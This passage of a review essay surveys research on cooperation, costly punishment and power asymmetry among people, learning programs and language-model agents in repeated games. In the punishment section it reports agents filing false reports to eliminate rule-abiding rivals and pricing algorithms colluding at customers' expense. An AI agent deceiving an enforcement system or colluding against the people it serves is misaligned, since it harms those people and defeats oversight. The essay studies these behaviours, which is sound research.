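With an equal start and no noise, cooperation was the most common winner in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality was in the other two. As in Axelrod's tournaments, cooperative strategies succeeded because they earned more from one another than aggressive strategies earned from them. Under the default prompt, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another and earned 3 points a round. They cooperated with aggressive strategies less than 3 per cent of the time, and those strategies earned about 1.1 points a round against them.

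Noise removed most of this advantage, even though the models wrote separate strategies for the noisy games. When aggressive strategies started with a 67 per cent majority in noisy games, they took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. They exceeded their starting share in three of the 12 combinations, in one case by only 3 points. The cooperative strategies thus did roughly as well as their starting share would predict, whereas without noise they often beat an aggressive majority. The matches were also very long, which favours reciprocity, so these results provide little evidence about agents that deal with each other only a few times.

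The count of 10 out of 12 is not very robust, because cooperative and neutral strategies often did almost equally well. Under Claude's default prompt, each won 49 per cent of runs. In *Not a Monolith*, a follow-up on four Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to write all the code, and cooperation led in 6 of 12 combinations. When another model rewrote the code for about a tenth of the strategies, the count rose to 9, while aggression's share changed by at most 4 percentage points. The more robust finding is that when nobody made mistakes, aggression took over in a smaller proportion of runs than its starting share. This held for all eight models when the three attitudes started with equal shares.

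### Strategies passed from one generation to the next

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let models learn from what worked before, which neither of those methods does. Groups of 12 agents played a donation game in which each gift doubled in value for the recipient. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

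No agent met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. Instead, each donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away when it was last a donor, and what the agent it gave to had itself given before that, going back up to three rounds. This allows indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps those who have helped others. The earlier history matters because refusing to help a miser may be justified.

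The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three of its five runs, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little on average, and GPT-4o became less generous in all five. In one example, Claude's opening gift rose from 40 per cent of its resources in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 per cent. Claude improved less when donors could see only the recipient's last gift.

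Small initial differences may have decided whether Claude succeeded. Average gifts in the first generation were 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold below which a population is bound to fail, but five runs are too few to establish one.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have risen or fallen across generations even if survival had been random. Giving was also risky, because only the richest six of the 12 agents survived and a gift made a competitor richer.

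### Comparing companies and model generations

Results differ on which company's models cooperate most. Claude did best in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, and Anthropic's larger models were the most cooperative in Affonso's. OpenAI's models came last in both. But in Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations of Western models, aggression was least successful with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini.

This is partly because the studies measure different things. Affonso measured how often models cooperate when nobody tells them to. Zúñiga Bolívar told models to write aggressive strategies and measured how well these did, so a model can look cooperative because it is bad at writing them. GPT-5.4 Mini's default aggressive strategies defected almost every time and averaged about 1.1 points a round, compared with 2.3 for its cooperative ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's default aggressive strategies cooperated more than 60 per cent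 of the time with cooperative strategies and averaged 2.3 points, compared with 2.8 for its cooperative ones. They took over more often than GPT-5.4 Mini's, but a population of them also earned about twice as much.

More capable models could make aggression more successful. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, its aggressive ones averaged 2.6 points a round instead of 1.6 and took over in 23 per cent of runs instead of 2 per cent.

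A company's name is also a poor guide because its models change. Among the smaller models that Affonso tested under the same conditions, cooperation by OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 29 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 57 per cent for Gemini 3. Affonso nevertheless concludes that the company predicts cooperation better than the model's generation does. The changes matter more to someone who has built up a working relationship with an agent, since an agent that used to reciprocate could start defecting after a routine upgrade.

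Models may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma and repeat what textbooks recommend. Affonso replaced the names of the moves with letters but left the familiar payoffs in place. Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompt is a better test. With an equal start and no noise, it raised aggression's success for all four Western models, from 2 to 24 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2 to 12 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. With an aggressive majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure rose from 24 to 65 per cent. Familiarity therefore probably explains some of the cooperation, but it doesn't explain all of it, because aggression still did worse than chance in the disguised games without noise.

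All of this evidence comes from models that are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) includes the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, but it uses a group game, which does not test reciprocity between two partners.

Group size may matter more than the age of the model. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Willis and colleagues found that newer models lead to worse outcomes in large populations, which would conflict with the cooperative results above. The revised version of their paper instead compares three recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and finds that outcomes worsen as groups grow. The models wrote selfish and public-spirited strategies for three group games, and 512 simulated users tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total earnings (0 per cent) to the best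 (100 per cent), groups of four reached 57 to 91 per cent, depending on the game, and groups of 64 reached 4 to 23 per cent.

The theory of reciprocity predicts this difference. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could not single out a cheat. In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute also weakened as groups grew, since a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of four but only 1/32 in a group of 64. Zúñiga Bolívar's agents, by contrast, met in pairs. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups of AI agents cannot rely only on imitating whoever earns most, and will also need something like reputation systems, ways to communicate, or limits on what agents can do.

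## Punishment among artificial agents

Costly punishment might help groups of AI agents that cannot otherwise single out a cheat, as it often helps people. It can help only if some agents give up some of their own payoff to punish, they punish mostly cheats, and the cheats respond by contributing more. Most experiments test only some of these conditions.

### Learning programs that can punish

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained groups of five reinforcement learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent learned from its own rewards and used separate neural networks to play the game and to decide whether to punish. The researchers trained each version 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds per run.

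Some versions let an agent punish the partner it had just played (direct punishment), some let an agent that had taken no part in the game punish one of the players (third-party punishment), and some allowed both. In some versions, agents also used a public reputation score to choose their partners at the start of each episode. An agent's score rose when it cooperated or punished a defector, and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator.

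Punishing took 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher. If the target had defected, the environment then gave the punisher some points. In one scheme it gave 7, so punishing a defector still meant a net loss of 3. No group learned to punish or to cooperate under this scheme, even when agents could choose partners by reputation. In the other scheme it gave 12, for a net gain of 2, and every version ended in cooperation.

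All the comparisons between mechanisms therefore come from agents that profited from punishing defectors, which is closer to collecting a bounty than to altruistic punishment. Groups with third-party punishment cooperated more than groups with direct punishment. Groups with both cooperated the most and got there soonest, but earned the least in total. Each time an agent punished a cooperator, the two lost a combined 13 points, and groups with third-party punishment never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Groups with direct punishment often punished cooperators early in training but later learned to punish only defectors. They earned the most, particularly when agents could choose their partners.

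The failure of the costly scheme is weak evidence about learning agents in general. Punishers gave up 3 points to take 3, whereas people in most of the experiments gave up 1 to take 3. The network that chose whether to cooperate also received no input showing whether its agent had just been punished, so a punishment could not change the target's next move. It could only change what the target learned over many rounds, and a punisher that learns independently gets no credit for that effect.

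Programs can learn to retaliate when doing so brings them later gains. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes 2020 work by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish deviations with temporary price wars. A program loses money by starting a price war, but it can recover the loss once high prices return. This makes the punishment more like tit-for-tat than altruistic punishment. Customers pay higher prices because of the cooperation it sustains.

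Designers can also build punishment into agents. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) presents learning agents that punish defection often and cooperation rarely, and proves that they converge to full cooperation in a public goods game. In its example, five agents have 1 unit each and a shared project triples contributions, so an agent that contributes its unit has a net loss of 0.4. If each of the other four fines a free rider more than 0.1 units, an agent does better by contributing. The proof assumes that the agents punish, so it doesn't show whether ordinary learners would come to punish on their own.

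### Language models given a punishing role

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) recreated Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment with language models. The agents played the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill and each member orders either a cheap meal or an expensive one that the others help pay for. Eight agents, all running Llama 3 70B, played in two groups of four.

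The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies. Reluctant cooperators ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. Easy-going cooperators always ordered the cheap meal and never punished. Cooperator-punishers ordered the cheap meal and punished anyone who did not. Moralists did the same and also punished those who failed to punish. After each meal, a formula made agents likely to copy others who had done better.

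The agents carried out their strategies almost without error, so the outcome depended on the fines. When being punished cost three or six times as much as punishing, the two punishing strategies displaced the reluctant cooperators. When the researchers let the model set both costs, reluctant cooperators took over.

These results are preliminary because they come from only six simulations of ten meals each. They show that a model can reliably play an assigned punisher, but that this is not enough to sustain cooperation if the fines are too small. They do not show whether language models are willing to punish, because the prompt told the punishers to do it.

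### Joining a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy chose to join a group with sanctions or a group without them, then played with the others in its group. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 extra tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment removed 3. The table compares some of the models with people in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design.

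| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 matched people's contributions while rarely punishing anyone. Every model used rewards more than punishment, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards do not reduce the total held by a group that is already cooperating, since they only move tokens from one member to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys 4. But the results do not show that sanctions caused the cooperation. Models that would contribute anyway may also be more likely to choose the sanctioning group, and the researchers did not test the same models without that group.

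Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to become free riders. Their o1-mini agents did, and some explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the sanctioning group and never free rode, and two of the five reasoning set-ups were run only once. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) also casts doubt on the conclusion. In its simulation, 225 residents chose where to live, sometimes at the expense of the whole population. Agents running o1-mini and o3-mini mostly served themselves, while agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are also reasoning models, accepted personal losses for the common good. The selfish reasoning models in both studies came from OpenAI, so how a developer trains its models may matter more than whether they reason.

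Punishment can leave a group poorer even when its members contribute more. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested the effect of letting four different models send messages in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of what the agents had, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Higher contributions increase the group's income before punishment, so the loss must have come from the punishment stage.

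When the project multiplied contributions by 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and earnings also rose. With four players, however, each contributed token returns a full token to its giver, so players lose nothing by contributing and this version is no longer a dilemma. Players could punish with and without messages at both multipliers, so the experiment does not measure the effect of punishment.

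### Whether the option to punish raises contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made the direct comparison by running the public goods game that Herrmann et al. had used in 16 cities on six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model played with and without punishment, in groups of four copies of itself. Each punishment point again cost 1 token and removed 3. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

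| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 billion** | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| **1.5 billion** | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| **3 billion** | 11.5 | 9.1 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| **7 billion** | 15.6 | 13.6 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| **14 billion** | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
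| **32 billion** | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Teo contrasts these small declines with a rise of about 12 tokens among people, from 3.0 to 15.2. The difference in direction is more informative than the difference in size, because the models' contributions did not collapse without punishment as people's did and so had less room to rise. The 7-billion-parameter model could have gained at most 4.4 tokens, and no model could have gained more than 12. Teo gives no margins of error for the changes.

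High contributors received more punishment at three of the six model sizes. This resembles the antisocial punishment in Muscat and Athens, but it can't fully explain why contributions fell. They fell most in the 3-billion model, where punishment was unrelated to contributions, and slightly in the 32-billion model, which mostly punished low contributors. If Teo counted punishment in points, a 32-billion agent that contributed one more token would lose 0.6 tokens by doing so but could expect to lose about 0.75 fewer to punishment. Contributing more would then have raised its earnings, yet the agents did not contribute more.

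The six Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024 and are all small. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters in almost the same game. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, in one case by 53 per cent of the endowment. Two newer Qwen models never punished, and their contributions did not change.

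The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest declines. Bin Tareaf takes this as a sign that punishment caused the declines, but the declines could also have led to more punishment, since falling contributions give agents more free riding to punish. Here too there was often little room to improve, since without punishment eight of eleven models were already contributing more than three quarters of their tokens in the last round.

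Punishment sometimes raises contributions. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a public goods experiment in which a language model punished in every run and always contributed more in the final round than when it could not punish. After some initial punishment, contributions stayed high without any more, much as Gächter says happens among people. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), by contrast, contributions stayed near zero when agents were told to maximise their final earnings, even though they could punish one another.

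Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to how another will behave. When Vallinder and Hughes added costly punishment to their donation game, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and Gemini 1.5 Flash punished excessively. Most of the models in these experiments are also much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may punish more accurately or respond better to fines.

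### Why models respond differently from people

Models can be very willing to punish, although Fehr and Gächter thought that anger drives people to do so. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an observer saw one player divide 30 points with another and could give up as many as 9 of its 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models tested punished unfair divisions more often than people did. They punished a 16–14 split far more often than an equal one, and the number of points they had to give up affected their decisions less than it affected people's.

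Asking models to rate their emotions before deciding made them punish still more. The question may have hinted that the unfairness mattered, so this doesn't show that the models felt anything. Unwillingness to punish cannot explain most of the failures in public goods games, because in Bin Tareaf's experiment the median model's agents bought punishment in 97 per cent of runs.

The word "punishment" may also affect models independently of the payoffs. Teo tested this by calling the points "deductions", "fees", "points" or "punishment" without changing their effects. Harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, and he concludes that the cost of the sanction explains the decline. But he never varied the cost, and the wording made a large difference. The 14-billion model gave 10.7 tokens in the last round when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". The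 7-billion model gave 16.0 tokens when the prompt used "fees", slightly more than it gave with no sanctions, so whether sanctions raised or lowered its contributions depended on the label.

Models may also have no lasting stake in the game, since the tokens they play for exist only in the prompt, whereas students take their money home. Anagnou and Salge argue that reward and punishment can maintain a norm only if agents act as if they care about what they stand to lose, and that experimenters usually give them such a stake through the prompt.

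Agents that ignore their payoffs will also ignore fines. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* provides some evidence that models can behave this way, though its game has no punishment. Six players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses its target they may lose all their savings. Four of the five models tested kept contributing even when there was no risk of losing their savings, so contributing could only cost them money. Most contributed less in this case when the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. But making agents care about their payoffs could create a different problem, because agents that care only about their own payoffs have no reason to pay for altruistic punishment.

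The best-supported explanation is that many models barely change their behaviour during the game. In Teo's experiment, the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the punishment it gave in the next. He concludes that models punish high contributors by reflex rather than in revenge. Two of the three model sizes that punished high contributors already did so in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. However, his program counted unreadable replies as zero punishment, which could have hidden some retaliation.

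Teo's other evidence is that agents' contributions stayed flat or rose in settings where people's contributions decline. This evidence is weaker, because contributions would also stay flat if copies of one model started with similar contributions and matched one another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* avoids this problem by pairing a model with five scripted partners. When the partners' behavior meant that any contribution would be wasted, none of the five models settled on contributing nothing. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy paid more at different levels of risk, yet they hardly changed their contributions. A model may therefore correctly identify how a fine affects its payoff and still not respond to the fine. Teo does not report the most direct test, which is whether agents contribute more after being fined, as Fehr and Gächter's students usually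 did.

### Penalties that a designer imposes

A platform that fines or suspends cheats doesn't need agents willing to give up something of their own to punish them. Dasgupta and Musolesi's profitable scheme is partly an institution like this, since the environment determines which punishments are deserved and rewards the agents that carry them out. Its success is evidence for designing the right incentives, but not that agents will enforce cooperation without being rewarded for it.

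An institution that relies on agents for information gives them a new way to cheat. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated agents that competed for social media attention, chatbot users or fish, and that could report one another for breaking rules. They trained or prompted half of the agents to behave badly. In the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent from the competition. Some of the badly behaved agents filed false reports against rivals, and in the social media and chatbot simulations the system removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones. These false reports were not altruistic, because the reporter gained from having one fewer competitor.

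Ye and Steinhardt's better systems tracked each agent's reliability and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. The best one removed half as many well-behaved agents and caught the same share of badly behaved ones.

A designer can also give one agent the job of punishing. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a manager sees what each other agent contributes and has separate budgets for punishing and rewarding them. The designer can pay the manager a salary or charge it for doing the job. Appointing a manager removes the problem of second-order free riders, because enforcement no longer depends on volunteers, but it makes the group depend on how the manager uses its position. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies corruption in a similar game, where a leader can fine every other member and nobody can fine the leader.

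## Reciprocity between unequal partners

A leader whom nobody else can fine has far more power than the rest of the group. Tit-for-tat and similar strategies work only if each player can make the other's defection unprofitable, so they assume that the players are more nearly equal. Whether reciprocity survives between unequal players depends on what the stronger player can do that the weaker one can't.

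| Kind of power | How it affects the stronger player's choice |
|---|---|
| **Giving larger benefits than the partner can return** | It loses little if the partner stops helping |
| **Having more to contribute** | It saves more by contributing nothing |
| **Punishing harder** | It can deter the partner, but the partner can't deter it |
| **Leaving for another partner** | It can avoid a cheat, or cheat and escape retaliation |
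| **Eliminating the partner** | It never has to face retaliation |

These kinds of power don't always go together. A large shop can easily replace a small supplier, for example, but may have no way to fine it.

### When the weaker player has less to give

*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models power as the ability to give larger benefits. In its version of the donation game, helping costs either player c. The stronger player's help is worth (1 + α)b to the weaker player, while the weaker player's help is worth only (1 − α)b to the stronger. The power asymmetry α runs from 0, when the players are equal, towards 1.

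Suppose the weaker player uses tit-for-tat. If the stronger player always cooperates, it earns

[(1 − α)b − c]/(1 − w).

If it always defects, it earns (1 − α)b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore pays only if

w > c/[(1 − α)b].

Alternating between defection and cooperation leads to the same condition. When α is 0, the condition reduces to the familiar threshold c/b. The weaker player's threshold is c/[(1 + α)b], which falls as α rises. The table gives both thresholds for b = 1 and c = 0.4.

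| α | Stronger player's gain per round of mutual cooperation | Weaker player's gain | w the stronger player needs | w the weaker player needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **0.25** | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| **0.5** | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| **0.6** | 0 | 1.2 | out of reach | 0.25 |

When α is 0.5 and w is 0.7, the stronger player earns 0.33 in total by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. The weaker player would earn 3.67 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. But its threat to stop helping has little force, because if cooperation ended, the stronger player would lose 0.1 a round and the weaker player 1.1. When α is 0.6 or higher, the stronger player gains nothing even from permanent mutual cooperation.

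The stronger player's threshold depends only on what it receives. If the stronger player's help were worth 1.5 and the weaker player's help were still worth 1, the threshold would stay at 0.4. Cooperation breaks down in this model because the weaker player has little to offer.

Inequality also makes reciprocity harder to start. If w is 0.9 and the players are equal, reciprocators need to make up only 7 per cent of the population to do better than defectors. If α is 0.5, strong players do better by reciprocating only if at least 44 per cent of weak players already reciprocate.

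### When the same player is sometimes strong and sometimes weak

Colnaghi and colleagues also consider players whose power changes from one relationship to the next. Each player meets an equal half the time, a stronger partner a quarter of the time and a weaker partner a quarter of the time. It can play either tit-for-tat or unconditional defection in each of these three cases, which gives eight strategies.

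In the donation game, strategies that take account of power rarely succeed. Selection favours defecting against everyone when w is low and reciprocating with everyone when w is high. A strategy that reciprocates only with equals does best only in large populations and within a narrow range of intermediate values of w.

The snowdrift game gives a different result. Two people need to clear a snowdrift from a road, and both benefit if either does it. The work costs 2c in total, which they share if both work. If only one works, that person bears the full cost. The table shows the payoffs in a single round with b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5.

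| | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Only the weaker player works** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Only the stronger player works** | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| **Neither works** | 0 | 0 |

With the payoffs here, a strategy that reciprocates with equals and superiors but defects against inferiors is stable when w is between 0.4 and 0.8. Selection also favours it in finite populations when w is fairly low. In the donation game, a weak player who expects a strong partner to defect does better by defecting too, since helping would only lower its payoff by c. In the snowdrift game, it does better by working, which earns it 0.7 instead of 0.

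Colnaghi and colleagues suggest that this division of labour maximises the two players' joint payoff. But the work reduces that payoff by the same amount whether one player does it or both do, so the pair earns 1.2 in that round either way. The weaker player is also using tit-for-tat, so it works alone once and then stops. If w is 0.6, the pair earns 1.2 over the whole relationship, compared with an average of 3 if both had reciprocated. The strategy succeeds because it exploits weaker partners. Its users are strong as often as they are weak, so their gains when strong compensate for being exploited when weak, but a permanently weak player would have no such gains.

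In both games, cooperation declines as α rises. In experiments that Colnaghi and colleagues cite, people also cooperated less in unequal prisoner's dilemmas than in equal ones. Those with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, while those with more to gain were more likely to start cooperating and slower to answer a defection with one of their own.

The model has two important limits. It defines power by benefits alone, and it allows players only tit-for-tat or unconditional defection. Colnaghi and colleagues defend this choice of strategies by arguing that if tit-for-tat can't displace defectors, no other cooperative strategy can. That argument is less convincing for unequal partners, who may do better with an exchange that isn't one for one. Suppose α is 0.6, the weaker player helps in every round, the stronger player helps in every second round, and each stops for good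 if the other breaks the pattern. The stronger player then averages 0.2 a round and the weaker player 0.4. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern if w is at least 0.64, so the two can cooperate even though the gap in benefits at this α rules out tit-for-tat, however long the relationship lasts.

### When one player has more to contribute

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, study public goods games in which players differ in two ways. A player's endowment e is what it receives each round and can contribute. Its productivity r is the number by which the project multiplies its contributions before dividing them equally. In a two-player game, full cooperation is possible only if player 1 satisfies

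w × r₂e₂/2 ≥ (1 − r₁/2)e₁,

and player 2 satisfies the same condition with the numbers swapped. The left side is what player 1 would lose in the next round if player 2 stopped contributing, weighted by the chance that there is a next round. The right side is what player 1 saves by keeping its own endowment.

A rich player saves more by withholding its contribution and loses less if cooperation ends. If both players have a productivity of 1.6 and an endowment of 50, full cooperation requires w to be at least 0.25. If one has 75 and the other 25, the rich player has reason to cooperate only if w is at least 0.75. Full contributions would give each player 80, a gain per round of 5 for the rich player and 55 for the poor one. A player with more than 80 per cent of the total endowment does worse under full cooperation than under none.

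Unequal endowments can help cooperation, however, if the players also differ in productivity. With equal endowments, the less productive player is more tempted to defect, because it gets less back from each token it contributes. Giving it a smaller endowment leaves it less to save by defecting and gives the other player more to withhold in retaliation. This also raises the players' combined payoff, since the more productive player contributes more of the tokens. If the productivities are 1.9 and 1.3, the w needed to sustain cooperation is lowest, at about 0.17, when the more productive player has 69 per cent of the total endowment.

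Hauser and colleagues tested these ideas online with 436 people, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. After the twentieth round, each further round had a 50 per cent chance of happening. The table also gives the lowest w at which the condition above allows full cooperation. The surplus is the pair's earnings minus its endowments.

| Endowments | Productivities | Lowest w for full cooperation | Share contributed | Surplus |
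|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 and 50** | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72% | 43% |
| **75 and 25** | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49% | 29% |
| **50 and 50** | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 73% | 44% |
| **75 and 25** | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 74% | 55% |
| **25 and 75** | 1.9 and 1.3 | none | 46% | 23% |

Players contributed less than half of their endowments in the two versions where full cooperation requires w above 0.5. In the last version, full cooperation is impossible at any w, because the rich but unproductive player would get 72.5 tokens if both contributed everything and 75 if neither contributed.

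Reciprocity failed mainly on the rich players' side. Hauser and colleagues counted a player as reciprocating if it contributed at least as large a share of its endowment as its partner had in the previous round. In the last version, the poor player did this 86 per cent of the time and the rich player only 45 per cent. Many rich players instead matched the number of tokens their partner gave. In 12 per cent of rounds both gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. Unequal partners can therefore disagree about what counts as an equal return, even if both are willing to reciprocate.

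Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, extended the theory to groups of any size. They found that the split of endowments that produces the most wealth is always more unequal than the most resilient split, which lets cooperation survive the lowest w. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and w at 0.5, their formula for the split that produces the most wealth gives the more productive player 87 per cent of the endowment, compared with 69 per cent under the most resilient split. At 87 per cent, that player is on the verge of defecting, so any fall in w would end full cooperation. In simulations, groups earned more with the less unequal split when conditions made cooperation difficult.

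Inequality therefore helps only if the more productive player has the larger endowment, and only up to a point. Even a player with a productivity of 1.9 has no reason to cooperate fully with this partner once that player holds more than 93 per cent of the total endowment.

### When one player can punish harder

A stronger player might also keep a weaker one cooperative by punishing it. Biologists have observed this in cleaner fish, which work in pairs to remove parasites from larger client fish but prefer to eat the clients' mucus. Females never punish males, but if a female cheats by eating mucus, her larger male partner chases her, and she behaves better the next time.

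In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) looked for the same pattern in 120 people. Each person played one 50-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner of equal power and another with a partner of different power. Mutual cooperation paid each player 1 unit and mutual defection paid 0. If only one player defected, the defector gained 3 units and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, a player could spend 1 unit on punishment, which took 4 units from the partner if the punisher was strong and 1 if the punisher was weak. Players could also sit out a round.

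*Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) repeated the study with another 120 players. This time each player chose how long to cooperate, from 0 to 5 seconds. Longer cooperation benefited both players, but whoever stopped first earned a bonus of 6 units. A strong player's punishment now reduced the partner's payoff by 6 units.

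| | Weak player, weak partner | Weak player, strong partner | Strong player, weak partner | Strong player, strong partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation, 2015** | 70% | 77% | 78% | 84% |
| **Cooperators who punished a defector, 2015** | 25% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| **Retaliation after punishment, 2015** | 0% | 21% | 0% | 24% |
| **Rounds sat out, 2015** | 12% | 19% | 4% | 8% |
| **Median seconds of cooperation, 2016** | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
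| **Punishment of less cooperative partners, 2016** | 19% | 14% | 41% | 30% |

In both experiments, weak and strong players alike cooperated more with a strong partner. But actual punishment didn't make them more cooperative. Among weak players in the 2015 experiment who had defected against a cooperator, 35 per cent cooperated in the next round if the partner had punished them and 43 per cent if not, which isn't a meaningful difference. When both players were strong, punishment lowered the figure from 71 to 22 per cent. The partner's cooperation mattered much more. Defectors switched to cooperation 48 per cent of the time if their partner had just cooperated and 10 per cent if the partner had also defected.

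Retaliation also differed from the pattern in cleaner fish. In the 2015 experiment, players retaliated only against strong punishers, though there were few chances to observe this. In the 2016 experiment, both strong and weak players retaliated, and weak players were no less likely to do so when their partner was strong.

The threat of punishment is the most likely reason players cooperated more with strong partners. A player in the 2015 game gained 2 units by defecting against a cooperator. A weak partner's fine of 1 could never cancel that gain, but a strong partner's fine of 4 outweighed it on average if the partner punished more than half the time. Strong cooperators punished weak defectors 59 per cent of the time, just enough to make defection unprofitable. Weak players also sat out more rounds in response, which a real subordinate may be unable to do.

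Weak players cooperated more with strong partners than with weak ones, but strong players cooperated less with weak partners than with strong ones, so inequality left average cooperation almost unchanged. In the 2015 experiment, cooperation averaged 77 per cent across both types of equal pair and 78 per cent in unequal pairs. The 2016 figures were similarly close. Colnaghi and colleagues cite the 2016 experiment as evidence that unequal power to punish promotes cooperation, but Bone and colleagues concluded that power asymmetries did not make strong players' punishment more effective.

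The experiments also involved only mild differences in power. Even when a strong player cooperated and then fined a cheat, the cheat finished the round ahead. Students risked only a few pence and knew that the fine could not escalate, whereas a female cleaner fish risks serious injury if she provokes a male. The results are therefore weak evidence about partners who can inflict ruinous losses.

### When one player can refuse to deal with the other

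In *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004), Majeski found that power can help cooperation. He simulated states on a grid where each state dealt only with its neighbours. States with high earnings multiplied, and those that ran out of resources died. Ten cooperative states started among 50 unconditional defectors, and only the cooperators received extra power.

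In some runs, this power was an extra point in every outcome. In others, it was a richer state's right to refuse a neighbour that had defected in three of their last six encounters. The table shows how often unconditional cooperators displaced the defectors, including runs in which cooperation later collapsed. Chicken is another name for the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, players prefer mutual cooperation to cheating a cooperator.

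| Game | No extra power | Extra points | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| **Chicken** | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| **Stag hunt** | 60% | 60% | 90% |

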